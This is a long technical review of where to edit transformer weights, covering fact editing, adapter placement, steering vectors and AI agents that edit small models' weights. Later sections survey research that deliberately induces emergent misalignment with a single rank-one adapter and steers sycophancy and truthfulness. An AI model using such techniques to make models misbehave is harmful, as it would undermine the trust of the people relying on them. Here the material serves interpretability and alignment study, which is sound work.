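| Version | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET, down-projections only | 99.5% | 92.8% | 71.4% |
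| PMET, both writing matrices | 99.5% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| PMET with MEMIT's division of the change | 96.7% | 78.4% | 77.3% |

Adding the attention output projection raised generalisation by 0.7 points and lowered locality by 2.8 points. With 1,000 edits, generalisation rose by the same amount, but locality fell by only 1.2 points.

One explanation is that changing more matrices simply makes a stronger edit. The third version helps to check this. MEMIT assigns each block an equal share of the remaining change, while PMET divides the remaining change by the square root of the number of blocks left. With six blocks to go, PMET assigns the first one 41% of the change instead of 17%. Dividing by the square root raised generalisation by 14.4 points and lowered locality by 5.9 points, a much better trade-off than adding the attention matrices. But generalisation had less room to rise from 92.8%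 than from 78.4%, so we can't conclude that attention edits are inherently less precise.

This ablation doesn't test the attention output projection as a replacement either. In every version, the down-projections do most or all of the work.

### Sharing one edit between attention and feed-forward blocks

*Balancing Knowledge Updates* came to a more favourable conclusion about attention. Liu and colleagues calculated an update for each kind of writing matrix with the MEMIT formula, then scaled the two:

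`W_down → W_down + (1 - α) Δ_down`

`W_attn → W_attn + α Δ_attn`

Here `W_attn` is the attention output projection and `α` is its share of the edit. `α` equals the summed causal tracing effects of the attention blocks divided by the total for attention and feed-forward blocks. It was 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, with attention edits in layers 2 to 4, and 0.1 for Mistral-7B, with attention edits in layers 3 to 6. Both models had feed-forward edits in layers 4 to 8.

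The method usually improved on MEMIT. These are the results for batches of 500 facts on zsRE. Portability is accuracy on related questions that an edit should carry over to.

| Model and method | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 91.1% | 54.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both matrices | 92.1% | 56.3% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 83.6% | 54.2% | 32.8% |
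| Mistral-7B, both matrices | 86.2% | 55.4% | 34.4% |

On a second dataset, the gain in edit success for Mistral was larger, from 72.2% to 77.8%. But with 300 zsRE facts in Qwen, the joint method had 94.0% edit success, slightly below AlphaEdit's 95.0%.

The locality results appear to contradict PMET's, possibly because the two methods combine the updates differently. PMET added the attention update to a full-strength feed-forward update, whereas the joint method reduced the feed-forward update by 30% in Qwen and 10% in Mistral. A weaker update to the down-projections should protect other facts, but it wouldn't explain why edit success also rose, so editing the attention matrices probably helped.

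Liu and colleagues also varied `α` between editing only feed-forward blocks and editing only attention. Intermediate values gave the best edit success and portability. Giving attention a larger share reduced both but slightly improved locality. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a direct comparison of the two writing matrices, and it favours giving most of the edit to the down-projection. However, the attention and feed-forward edits differed in number and were made in different layers.

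The paper argues that attention stores facts, but the results don't require this. An early attention edit can also help because its output reaches the feed-forward blocks, which may then respond more strongly to the new fact.

### Adapters on attention or on feed-forward blocks

Studies of low-rank adapters compare attention and feed-forward training with better controls, although the adapters spread the change over the whole model. The original LoRA paper recommended training adapters only on attention matrices, and many later users followed this advice. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model.

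An adapter's rank is the number of direction pairs it adds to each matrix. Feed-forward matrices are larger, so an adapter of the same rank has more trainable parameters there. Thinking Machines therefore compared rank 256 on attention (about 250 million trainable parameters in the Llama model) with rank 128 on the feed-forward blocks (about 240 million). The company also tried a range of learning rates for each condition, so that a poorly chosen rate would not skew the comparison.

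The feed-forward adapters reached a considerably lower loss on instruction-following data than the attention adapters. They also did better on a small set of reasoning examples and in reinforcement learning on maths problems. Training attention as well gave no clear improvement. Earlier studies reached similar conclusions, although one found that adding attention helped.

*Method comparison*, from Hugging Face's adapter library PEFT, reports a smaller check of the same idea. The library's default setting, rank 32 on the query and value projections, reached 48.2% test accuracy. Rank 10 on the three feed-forward matrices, with about as many trainable parameters, scored higher.

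Thinking Machines suggests a gradient-based explanation. For two training examples with gradients `g_i` and `g_j`, the dot product `g_i · g_j` measures how much a small training step on one example affects the model's prediction on the other. This product sums over all the weights, so the largest matrices usually contribute most. Early in fine-tuning, these dot products approximately determine how the model learns. Adapters on the feed-forward blocks preserve most of the sum and therefore behave much like full fine-tuning, while attention adapters omit most of it.

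If this is correct, feed-forward blocks are good places to train largely because they are big, and they would not need to have a special role in storing facts. The explanation applies less well to a targeted edit, where the aim is often to affect other examples as little as possible.

These results don't isolate the effect of the down-projection, because the feed-forward adapters also covered the gate and up-projections. The experiments also measured how well a model learned from thousands of examples, not whether it could learn one new fact without changing neighbouring facts.

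### Why depth matters when a question needs two steps

A block can use only what earlier blocks have written, so the depth of an edit matters when the model has to do more with a new fact than repeat it.

Suppose an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, and we ask which language people speak in the city where the Space Needle is. The model has to get from the Space Needle to Paris and then from Paris to French, two steps that researchers call hops. An early edit adds "Paris" to the residual stream before most of the layers have run. Attention can then carry it to other tokens, and later feed-forward blocks can use it to retrieve "French". If the edit acts only near the end, those blocks may already have retrieved the language of Seattle. The edited model could then answer "Paris" when we ask for the city but "English" when we ask for the language.

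The opposite problem arises if the edit concerns the second hop. Suppose we leave the Space Needle in Seattle, but edit the model to output French as the language spoken in Seattle. "Seattle" does not appear in our question, so the model first has to derive it from "Space Needle". The residual stream may not represent Seattle until after the edited block, in which case the edit will have no effect.

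*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) found evidence of this second problem. When a question mentioned a subject only indirectly, models tended to retrieve facts about it from deeper feed-forward layers than when the question named it. Standard methods edit only the shallower layers, which the paper identifies as the reason they do poorly on multi-hop questions. Its method, IFMET, edits both shallow and deep feed-forward layers and does significantly better.

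Moving the whole edit to a later layer would therefore not solve the problem. It might help with facts needed in the second hop, but a new fact needed in the first hop would become available too late. Writing the fact at two depths covers both cases, but it changes more weights.

Methods that do well on ordinary tests still struggle with multi-hop questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models edited with PMET or MEMIT cannot reason with the new facts. The joint attention and feed-forward method showed a similar gap after 100 zsRE edits on Qwen2.5-7B, with 97.0% edit success but only 55.0% portability.

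This is also a serious limitation of the 460-location comparison. It tested whether the model could recall the edited fact from direct or reworded prompts, but not whether the model could use the fact in a second step. Later layers might look worse on a test that required this.

### Why the same depth suits one method and not another

ROME acts at the subject's name, whereas the gradient training used by Yang and colleagues can change how a matrix responds at any token, including the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. By a later layer, attention has usually given that token information about both the subject and the relation. A down-projection there can respond to the combination and raise the score of the new answer without relying on further attention.

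This probably explains why fine-tuning succeeded in almost every layer while ROME failed in the last block of GPT-J. It may also explain some of the decline in generalisation near the end of the network. The vector at the last token contains more information about how the question was worded, so an edit that responds to it may fail when the question is reworded. Yang and colleagues did not test these explanations directly.

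An edit in an early layer goes through more processing before the model produces its answer. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this processing for AlphaEdit in layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B. They added a change in a chosen direction at one layer and compared that direction with the change's direction at layer 8. The cosine similarity was multiplied by roughly 0.73 per layer, so a change made in layer 4 had a similarity of only about 0.28 by layer 8.

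Later blocks are supposed to transform what earlier ones write, and a change from "Paris" to associated facts such as "French" would also lower the cosine similarity, so 72% of the edit was not necessarily useless. The lower similarity was a problem for AlphaEdit because that method is meant to produce one particular vector at layer 8.

Distance only partly explains why AlphaEdit missed its target. When Chen and colleagues edited only layer 8, the change had no distance to travel, yet the shortfall was larger than when they edited several layers. Each update typically achieved only about half of its requested change, so editing five layers provided more chances to close the gap.

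### Choosing the layer automatically

Most current methods still edit the same group of layers for every fact. Chen and colleagues edit the down-projections in layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B, 3 to 8 of GPT-J and 13 to 17 of GPT-2 XL, following earlier work that used causal tracing. In their method, gradient descent determines how much each of these layers contributes to the edit. They did not separately test whether dividing the edit this way improves the results.

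Other methods choose a layer for each fact. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, introduce MOSE, which rotates a matrix's outputs instead of adding an update to the matrix. To choose a layer, MOSE considers three quantities:

- how far the layer's current output is from the output that would give the new answer
- how strongly the layer's hidden units respond to the prompt
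- how large the layer's existing weight matrix is

It divides the required change by the other two quantities and picks the layer with the smallest result. This favors a layer that already responds strongly to the subject and needs a relatively small change. It then edits that layer and the two next to it.

Causal tracing searches for the layer that contributes most to the old answer, while MOSE's rule estimates where the new answer would be easiest to add. The previous section's results suggest that ease of adding the new answer is more relevant to overriding a fact.

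Xu and colleagues tested the rule on LLaMA3-8B with 500 successive batches of ten CounterFact facts. They compared editing ROME's usual layer, a single layer chosen by the rule, and the chosen layer with its two neighbours. ROME's usual layer did worst, and the three layers together did best. The full method reached 94.2% edit success, 93.6% generalisation and 88.2% locality.

They conclude that knowledge is distributed across layers, so a fixed layer can't suit every fact. A simpler possible explanation is that a fixed layer has to store all 5,000 facts, whereas a rule that picks different layers spreads them out. Repeated edits to one matrix can damage it, so spreading them may help even if the choice of layer for each fact is no better than chance. Choosing a random layer for each fact, with the same number of edits per layer, would distinguish the two explanations. The group of three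 also has the advantage of changing three matrices instead of one.

### Unequal sizes, missing matrices and learning rates

The five choices in the 460-location study differ greatly in size. For LLaMA-3-8B, the model's dimensions give these totals:

| Part trained in one layer | Weights |
|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 41.9 million |
| Down-projection or up-projection | 58.7 million each |
| Whole feed-forward block | 176.2 million |
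| Entire layer | 218.1 million |

Training an entire layer changes 3.7 times as many weights as training only its down-projection, which could explain why it generalises better and affects other abilities more. Training a random 27% of the layer's weights would be a fairer comparison with the down-projection. But size can't explain why training the down-projection preserves capability better than training attention, because the attention matrices have fewer weights in total.

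The study also did not train the gate projection or the attention output projection separately. Its attention condition combined the output projection with the query, key and value projections, which the algebra suggests are much harder to edit precisely. A poor result for the group is therefore weak evidence about the output projection alone.

All 460 runs used the same zsRE facts, so we do not know whether the same layers would do well or badly on another dataset. Edit success at the chosen locations stayed above 98% on CounterFact, real-world facts from Wikipedia and medical facts. But generalisation varied widely, from 74.4% on zsRE to 11.8% on CounterFact for the same location in Qwen. The study also measured the model's capability instead of using the usual locality test. Scores on maths or translation would probably not reveal that an edit moving the Space Needle to Paris had also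 moved Pike Place Market there.

Learning rates are harder to equalise. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using one rate for both would have made one of them look worse than it was. Different matrices and depths could also need different rates. Trying five rates at each of 460 locations would take 2,300 training runs, so tuning the rate for each location is much easier in a study of two or three locations than in a map of the whole model.

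## Which layer should be edited to change a behaviour rather than a fact?

ROME takes its key from the last token of a subject's name. A behaviour such as agreeing with users who are wrong has no subject and can appear in any conversation, so no particular token can supply a key. There is also no single new answer that a gradient search could make more likely.

In other ways a behaviour is easier to edit. It often corresponds to one measurable direction in the residual stream. The edit can also act at the token where the model makes its next prediction. Attention then does not have to carry a signal there from a name, which removes the main objection to editing the last block.

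### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

A steering vector is a direction that we add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, reports that such vectors reliably change how often a model refuses requests, how helpful it is and how it writes. Researchers often find one by averaging the model's internal states over responses that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over responses that do not.

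Call this vector `s`. Adding `s` to a linear layer's bias, a fixed vector that some layers add to their output, would make the change permanent, but the down-projections in Qwen and Llama models have no bias. Skianis and Likas (2026) tested a workaround in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They found the hidden unit whose activation varied least, divided `s` by that activation, and added the result to the unit's column in the down-projection. The unit then adds roughly `s` at every token, even where it does not help. On average, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.3 to 47.1.

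A rank-one edit to a down-projection adds `(v · a) s` to its output, where `a` is the layer's input activations. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes this as a steering vector, `s`, with an input-dependent weight, `v · a`. A rank-one edit to the attention output projection works the same way.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) found that steering after a whole transformer block can express more than steering the feed-forward output alone. Adding a constant vector has the same effect in either place, because the model adds the feed-forward output to the residual stream. The two differ only when the shift depends on the input, since an adapter after the block can also use what earlier blocks have added to the residual stream.

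The choice of layer seems to matter less for behaviours than for facts. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors for reasoning at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and most had similar effects on the scores at the readout. But the shift that a vector caused in later layers was nearly perpendicular to those layers' own steering vectors. Someone who moves an edit to another layer should therefore measure a new vector there.

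The vector also has to stay in the residual stream through many layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, around blocks 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. When the subtraction came earlier, the blocks before it had not yet computed anything from the vector that could produce the behaviour on its own.

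### Adding the vector only in the right context

A feed-forward block can restrict a steering vector to one context much more sharply than a rank-one edit can. The construction uses one hidden unit, `j`, and writes to all three feed-forward matrices:

- row `j` of the gate projection and row `j` of the up-projection both become `αp`
- column `j` of the down-projection becomes `s / (α silu(α))`

Here `p` is a direction that detects the context from the normalised residual stream `x`. We scale `p` so that `p · x` is about 1 in the right context and near 0 elsewhere. The constant `α` is 5 in Skianis and Likas's script. When `p · x` is 1, the unit's activation is `α silu(α)`, which cancels the divisor, so the unit adds exactly `s`.

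The unit multiplies two copies of the match, so a weak match has very little effect:

| Match with the context | Share of `s` from the gated unit | Share of `s` from a linear detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 1.9% | −50% |

A rank-one edit to either the down-projection or the attention output projection is a linear detector. Linear edits give no reason to prefer one matrix to the other, but the feed-forward block has an advantage for changing behaviour because it already contains a nonlinear function that can act as a switch. Using that switch means editing the gate and up-projections, which determine when the model adds something, as well as the down-projection, which determines what it adds.

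The new unit replaces an old one, so the script chooses a unit that normally contributes almost nothing. It finds `p` with a regression that separates the target position from other positions and from ordinary text. The whole edit changes 2,688 of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 494 million weights. Perplexity stayed at about 17.3 with this detector.

### What four AI models wrote

Besides testing scripts, Skianis and Likas gave four AI models sixteen examples of a task and asked each to edit Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it could do the task without examples. The editors were Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 4 Argon from Google and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI. The six tasks were giving antonyms, naming capitals, forming the past tense, translating English words into French, doubling a number and adding seven. Each editor could read and overwrite any weight and run the small model up to 50 times,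 but it could not use gradients.

The small model can already do these tasks fairly well when the prompt contains examples. Earlier research found that such examples act largely by shifting the residual stream in one direction, called the task vector. An editor can measure this shift at the last token of the prompt and use it as `s`. Nobody told the editors about task vectors, but injecting one was the main strategy in 89 of 138 runs, according to another AI model that classified their explanations.

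The unedited model scored at most 3% on any task without examples in the prompt, and averaged 89.3% with sixteen. The table compares these scores with those of the edited models, which saw no examples.

| Method | Runs finished | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 4.4 million |
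| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0% | 87.6% | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 545,664 |
| LoRA, query and value projections | 18 of 18 | 87.9% | 87.9% | 22.0 million |
| Rank-one training, one down-projection | 18 of 18 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 4.4 million |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 18 of 18 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 494 million |

(Fable's average is higher with the unfinished runs because both of its abandoned edits were accurate, although one had raised perplexity above 800.)

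None of the differences between the editors and gradient training remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rank-one result may be the most useful for choosing a layer. Training about 5,800 numbers in a single down-projection worked as well as training every weight in the model. The layer came from a shortlist of five between a third and five sixths of the way through the network, so this does not show that the last block would work as well.

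The editors had an advantage because they had prior knowledge of the tasks and often added extra examples. When Skianis and Likas forbade this, Gemini fell to 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra to 81.0%, while gradient methods scored 86.5% to 88.2% on the same data.

#### Where the edits were

Skianis and Likas also examined the changed weights of 87 completed edits. Of these, 32 used the gated unit. Another 17 changed only the values in one down-projection and relied on the existing hidden units to detect the context. The other 38 changed token embeddings (the table of token vectors at the start of the model) or other matrices.

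Some of the embedding edits were simple. Each prompt put a word after "Input:" and left a blank after "Output:". DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model from a separate test, copied the vectors for "English" and "French" into the embedding entries for "Input" and "Output", without editing any transformer block. The small model then translated 83.7% of the test words correctly, with no change in perplexity.

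The edit location depended heavily on the editor. Fable wrote 14 of the gated units, while GPT-6 Astra wrote none and usually changed a down-projection or the embeddings. Both were accurate, so an editor's choice of location is weak evidence that the location is best.

The same caution applies to Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has few full-attention blocks. Every edit to its base version was in a feed-forward projection or the embeddings, not attention. These edits averaged 91.0%, against 95.6% for putting sixteen examples in the prompt. But GPT-6 Astra wrote all the edits, and nobody asked it to try attention, so its habits could explain the choice of layers as well as the architecture does.

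Skianis and Likas tested whether the gated units and down-projection changes were responsible for each edit's effect by applying them without the rest of the edit. In 37 of 47 cases, these changes kept at least 90% of the accuracy, though in 28 of those the edit contained no other changes. Five of Gemini's edits included a gated unit but got most of their effect from other changes.

#### The wrong condition

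When the prompt used "Q:" and "A:" instead of "Input:" and "Output:", the accuracy of Fable's edits fell to 13%. With the same labels, putting examples in the prompt still gave 89%, while LoRA gave 60% and the trained rank-one change gave 48%.

This happened because the detectors had mostly learned to recognise the prompt format instead of the task. The most important gated units did not fire on ordinary text, but they fired about two thirds as strongly on the other five tasks as on their own (medians of 4.0 and 6.1).

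Telling GPT-6 Astra in advance that it would be tested on four wordings raised its average across them from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84% and the edits grew to a median of 8.7 million weights. On five further wordings that no editor knew about, the edits reached only 21%, about the same as gradient training (17% to 30%). Examples in the prompt reached 80%.

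Format detectors also cause problems when two edits are combined in one model. Skianis and Likas added together pairs of edits that worked separately, and nine of the eleven combinations left one task below 8%. Gemini did much better when given information about the first edit and the examples for both tasks. In one case, the fault was in the detectors, which are in the gate and up-projections. Gemini rewrote the detectors of 12 of the 13 hidden units that handled antonyms, so that they no longer fired on country names, and left the units' down-projection columns unchanged because they were already correct. It then added new units for capitals, and the resulting model scored 90% on antonyms and 86% on capitals.

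#### Edit size and damage

Across all the models in the study, none of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%. Four of the 41 edits that changed between 100,000 and 10 million weights did, as did five of the 14 larger edits.

Edit size is probably not the whole cause, because the editors often made large edits when a task was difficult. The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to how much each one changed. Rank-one training altered 4.4 million weights but raised average perplexity only from 17.3 to 17.5. But low perplexity does not guarantee that an edit is harmless. Gemini's edits lowered accuracy on the other five tasks by an average of 13 points when the prompt included examples. Two of those edits changed only 4,478 weights.

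#### Reasoning before answering

Word tasks are a rather narrow kind of behaviour. In a broader test, the editors received sixteen worked solutions to school maths problems and had to make Qwen2.5-1.5B solve such problems from the bare prompt. The unedited model often answered without reasoning and got 40.8% right. After four edits, three by GPT-6 Astra and one by Gemini, it reasoned almost every time and averaged 59.1%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the unedited model's prompt gave 59.0%.

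Two of the four edits were rank-one changes to a down-projection in a middle layer. One of these shifted the residual stream in almost the same direction as the phrase did (cosine similarity 0.95). Gemini put gated units in the last block, and GPT-6 Astra's remaining edit rewrote two token embeddings. Edits in quite different locations can therefore produce the same behaviour, and none of the four changed perplexity.

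### When one direction is not enough

Adding a fixed vector can select which of its abilities a model uses, but it cannot make the model do a calculation it is incapable of. A script that always wrote the gated unit scored 84% on antonyms and 90% on capitals, but 38% on translation and almost nothing on arithmetic, where the right output depends on the digits of the input. The AI editors did better partly because they changed strategy when the vector failed.

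Some of these strategies required the attention mechanism. To make Qwen2.5-7B count the letters in a word, Gemini computed the length of every token from its spelling and wrote the lengths into the embeddings. It then used an attention head to add them up across the word's tokens. This gave 100% accuracy, compared with 53% for LoRA on the same sixteen examples. No edit to a down-projection could add the lengths, because a feed-forward block processes each token separately. The drawback was that the edit changed most of the model's weights.

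Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, also chose where to edit based on the calculation they needed. Their AI editor, Claude Opus 5.5, made an image classifier more robust to noise by rewriting nearly idle feed-forward units as gates. Each gate opened when the internal state moved in the direction that noise usually pushes it, and then subtracted that shift.

Two of their other edits changed weights outside the feed-forward blocks, in small models that turn commands into actions. One model had been trained on the command "jump" only on its own. The editor moved the vector for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added a row to the readout for the new action. Changing these 257 weights raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 0% to 99.8%. Another model had learned "around left" but not "around right". Rank-one changes to its attention values raised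 accuracy from 17.6% to 89.6%.

### Rank-one adapters for studying misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They induce it in small models to study how it works. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) credits Turner and colleagues (2025) and Soligo and colleagues (2025) with showing that a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause it. The simplest setup puts this adapter on the down-projection of one middle layer.

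Placing the adapter on the down-projection makes the trained change easy to inspect. The adapter adds `(v · a) u` to the residual stream, so its effect at each token is a fixed direction, `u`, scaled by one number, `v · a`. Researchers can plot that number across a conversation to see when the adapter acts, or compare `u` with directions from other models. On a gate projection, the same adapter's effect on the residual stream would have no fixed direction.

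The adapter acts only partly as a steering vector. The Alignment Forum post *emergent misalignment on a budget* trained adapters on single layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and extracted steering vectors from them, which only partly reproduced the misalignment. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) did something similar for models that infer facts their training data only implies. The extracted vectors matched the adapters in early layers, but their results varied more and generalised worse. A constant vector loses the information about when to act, which may explain some of the gap.

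Rank one is also chosen for convenience. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) tested adapters with ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at about rank 50.

The direction seems to matter more than the matrix that writes it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small set of directions from the residual stream throughout training, so no matrix could use them. No broad misalignment appeared in a version that left the model's general assistant direction alone. Removing the same number of random directions left the misalignment rate at 27.5%, close to the rate with no removal. The random directions may have carried less of the model's normal activity, so this comparison is not quite even.

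When training can change every matrix, attention heads appear to account for much of the change in behaviour. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They used adapters on both attention and feed-forward matrices, then replaced the outputs of five attention heads in each version with those of the original model.

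| Training data | Misaligned answers | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in every version. The test used only nine prompts, with sixteen answers to each. It also doesn't show that the heads' own weights were responsible, because a head's output changes whenever the output of earlier blocks changes. The heads could be carrying a direction that down-projections had added. Haseeb and Tahir ranked only attention heads, so they did not measure how much the feed-forward blocks contributed.

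### Truthfulness and reasoning length

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, compared the two writing matrices more directly. They treated each attention head's part of the output projection and each column of every down-projection as a separate component. For each layer, they measured one steering vector in the attention output and another in the feed-forward output.

Steer2Edit looks at how a component's average output lines up with the relevant vector. If it points the same way, the edit strengthens that part of the output, and if it points the opposite way, the edit weakens it. Components with only weak alignment stay unchanged. Each edit is rank one:

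`ΔW = λ s (W^T s)^T / ||W^T s||`

where `s` has length 1 and `λ` sets the strength and sign. Applied to any input, this multiplies the part of the component's output along `s` by `1 + λ / ||W^T s||` and leaves the rest alone. The method therefore adjusts what a component already writes, whereas the gated unit writes something new into a unit that was doing very little.

The best locations to edit depended on the behaviour. A small number of attention heads contained most of the useful edits for truthfulness and for resisting attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, while the useful edits for shorter reasoning were spread over many down-projection columns. The pattern held when Sun and colleagues allowed edits to only one kind of component at a time.

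In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised the share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer from 40.3% to 53.1%, but accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it cut the average length of reasoning on a set of maths problems from 6,675 tokens to 4,045.

The Steer2Edit paper also tested AlphaEdit on one down-projection a third of the way through LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and truthfulness barely changed, going from 40.3% to 39.9%. This is not a fair test of the down-projection, because AlphaEdit changed a single layer under a strict constraint that protected ordinary prompts, while Steer2Edit could change every layer.

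The evidence that truthfulness is located in particular heads is also weaker than it looks. Wang and Veitch found that many random sets of heads worked about as well as carefully chosen ones once they trained the best edit for each set. Steer2Edit can only adjust existing contributions, so it tends to select components that already write in the right direction. A method that writes new contributions could find other locations that work.

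### Sycophancy

Studies disagree in the same way about the location of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and then challenged their answers with remarks such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes to detect when a model was giving in, and steered the model in the opposite direction. The table shows accuracy after the challenge.

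| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Steering attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Steering feed-forward outputs | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Steering the residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| Telling the model to stay truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |

A direction that detects a behaviour is not always a good one for changing it. In Gemma, probes on the feed-forward outputs detected sycophancy with up to 97% accuracy, but steering with them made the model slightly worse. Steering with a random direction in the same place gave 45.1%, which was better than the result with the probe's direction.

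This does not show that a weight edit should target attention. Genadi and colleagues added a constant vector to a head's output, which the output projection turns into another constant vector added to the residual stream. A down-projection in the previous block could add the same vector, although the attention block in between would then also receive it as input. The better results probably come from finding better directions and from acting at several heads at once. For Llama, asking the model for the truth worked almost as well as the intervention.

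Feed-forward edits can also reduce sycophancy. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) doubled the activations of ten hidden units in Qwen3-4B, which has the same effect as doubling their columns in the down-projections. On 50 new questions with false premises, the model corrected the user 72% of the time, up from 44%.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, trained about 3% of what they call neurons in selected feed-forward blocks of Gemma-2-2B. The neuron indices actually refer to entries of the residual stream, so the training changed the gate and up-projection weights that read from those entries and the down-projection weights that write to them. For both this method and an earlier one that trains 48 attention heads, they measured how often the model preferred a sycophantic answer to a neutral one.

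| Questions about | Unedited | Feed-forward training | Attention-head training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 89.8% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 90.4% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 50.1% |

Feed-forward training removed the preference on two sets of questions but created one on the third. Attention-head training changed almost nothing. The training data and procedures also differed, so the table doesn't show which location is better. It does show that an edit can look successful on one test of a behaviour but worsen the results on another.

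### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

Genadi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lee and colleagues, from 2024, that steered toxicity through feed-forward blocks, and other work from that year that steered truthfulness through attention heads. Toxic language is a good candidate for a down-projection edit because some columns may directly favour offensive words. Weakening such a column makes those words less likely wherever its hidden unit fires, but it doesn't reduce hostile text that uses ordinary vocabulary.

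The goal of removing hazardous knowledge is to make it hard to recover, not only to stop the model from giving certain answers. A steering direction that makes those answers vague or wrong would leave the facts in the weights. Guo and colleagues' results on erasing facts are therefore a better guide here than work on changing behaviour. Those results support training the feed-forward blocks that look up a fact, including their gate and up-projections.

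## Why do AI agents that edit weights often pick the last block's down-projection?

In two studies from November 2026, AI agents tried to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths or computational biology. The papers list the changed matrices for seven of the resulting edits. All seven changed the last block's down-projection, and six changed nothing else.

Agents most likely pick this layer because it is convenient. This small model often fails by repeating itself, and an edit just before the readout can predictably make particular words less likely. At least one of the studies also barred the agent from editing anything later in the network. However, agents working on other tasks often edited attention instead.

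### The original edit was in the middle of the model

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, introduced the term weight-space programming. In their best-known experiment, they asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run up to 50 forward passes of the small model, each on a batch of problems or texts.

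On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of the unedited model's answers ran into the 32,768-token limit, usually because the model was repeating itself. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how Astra dealt with this:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between the average residual streams for the two kinds of text, scaled to length 1, gave a "loop direction" `u`.
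2. For each column `d_j` of a down-projection, `u · d_j` measures how strongly the column pushes towards looping. Astra replaced the column with `d_j − α (u · d_j) u`.
3. With `α` = 1, this removes the push. With `α` = 6, a push of 1 becomes a push of −5, so the column now steers the model away from looping.

Applying this with `α` = 1 to every column in layers 15 and 19 raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, compared with 12.5% for a random direction. The final edit used `α` = 6 on only 64 columns in each layer, which is 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. It raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that hit the token limit to 33.1%.

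The edit that started this line of research was not in the last block, since eight blocks follow layer 15 and four follow layer 19. Astra chose the layers by experiment. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that Astra wrote programs and ran the model instead of spotting the fault in the raw numbers. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt had even mentioned looping as a possible issue.

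The edit mostly let the model use an ability it already had. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that, in an independent re-run, the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode switched off. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the maths score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

### Three maths searches chose the same matrix

Hu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same small model and a budget of 50 forward requests and ran the maths search three times from scratch. Every search ended with an edit to the down-projection in layer 23, the last block.

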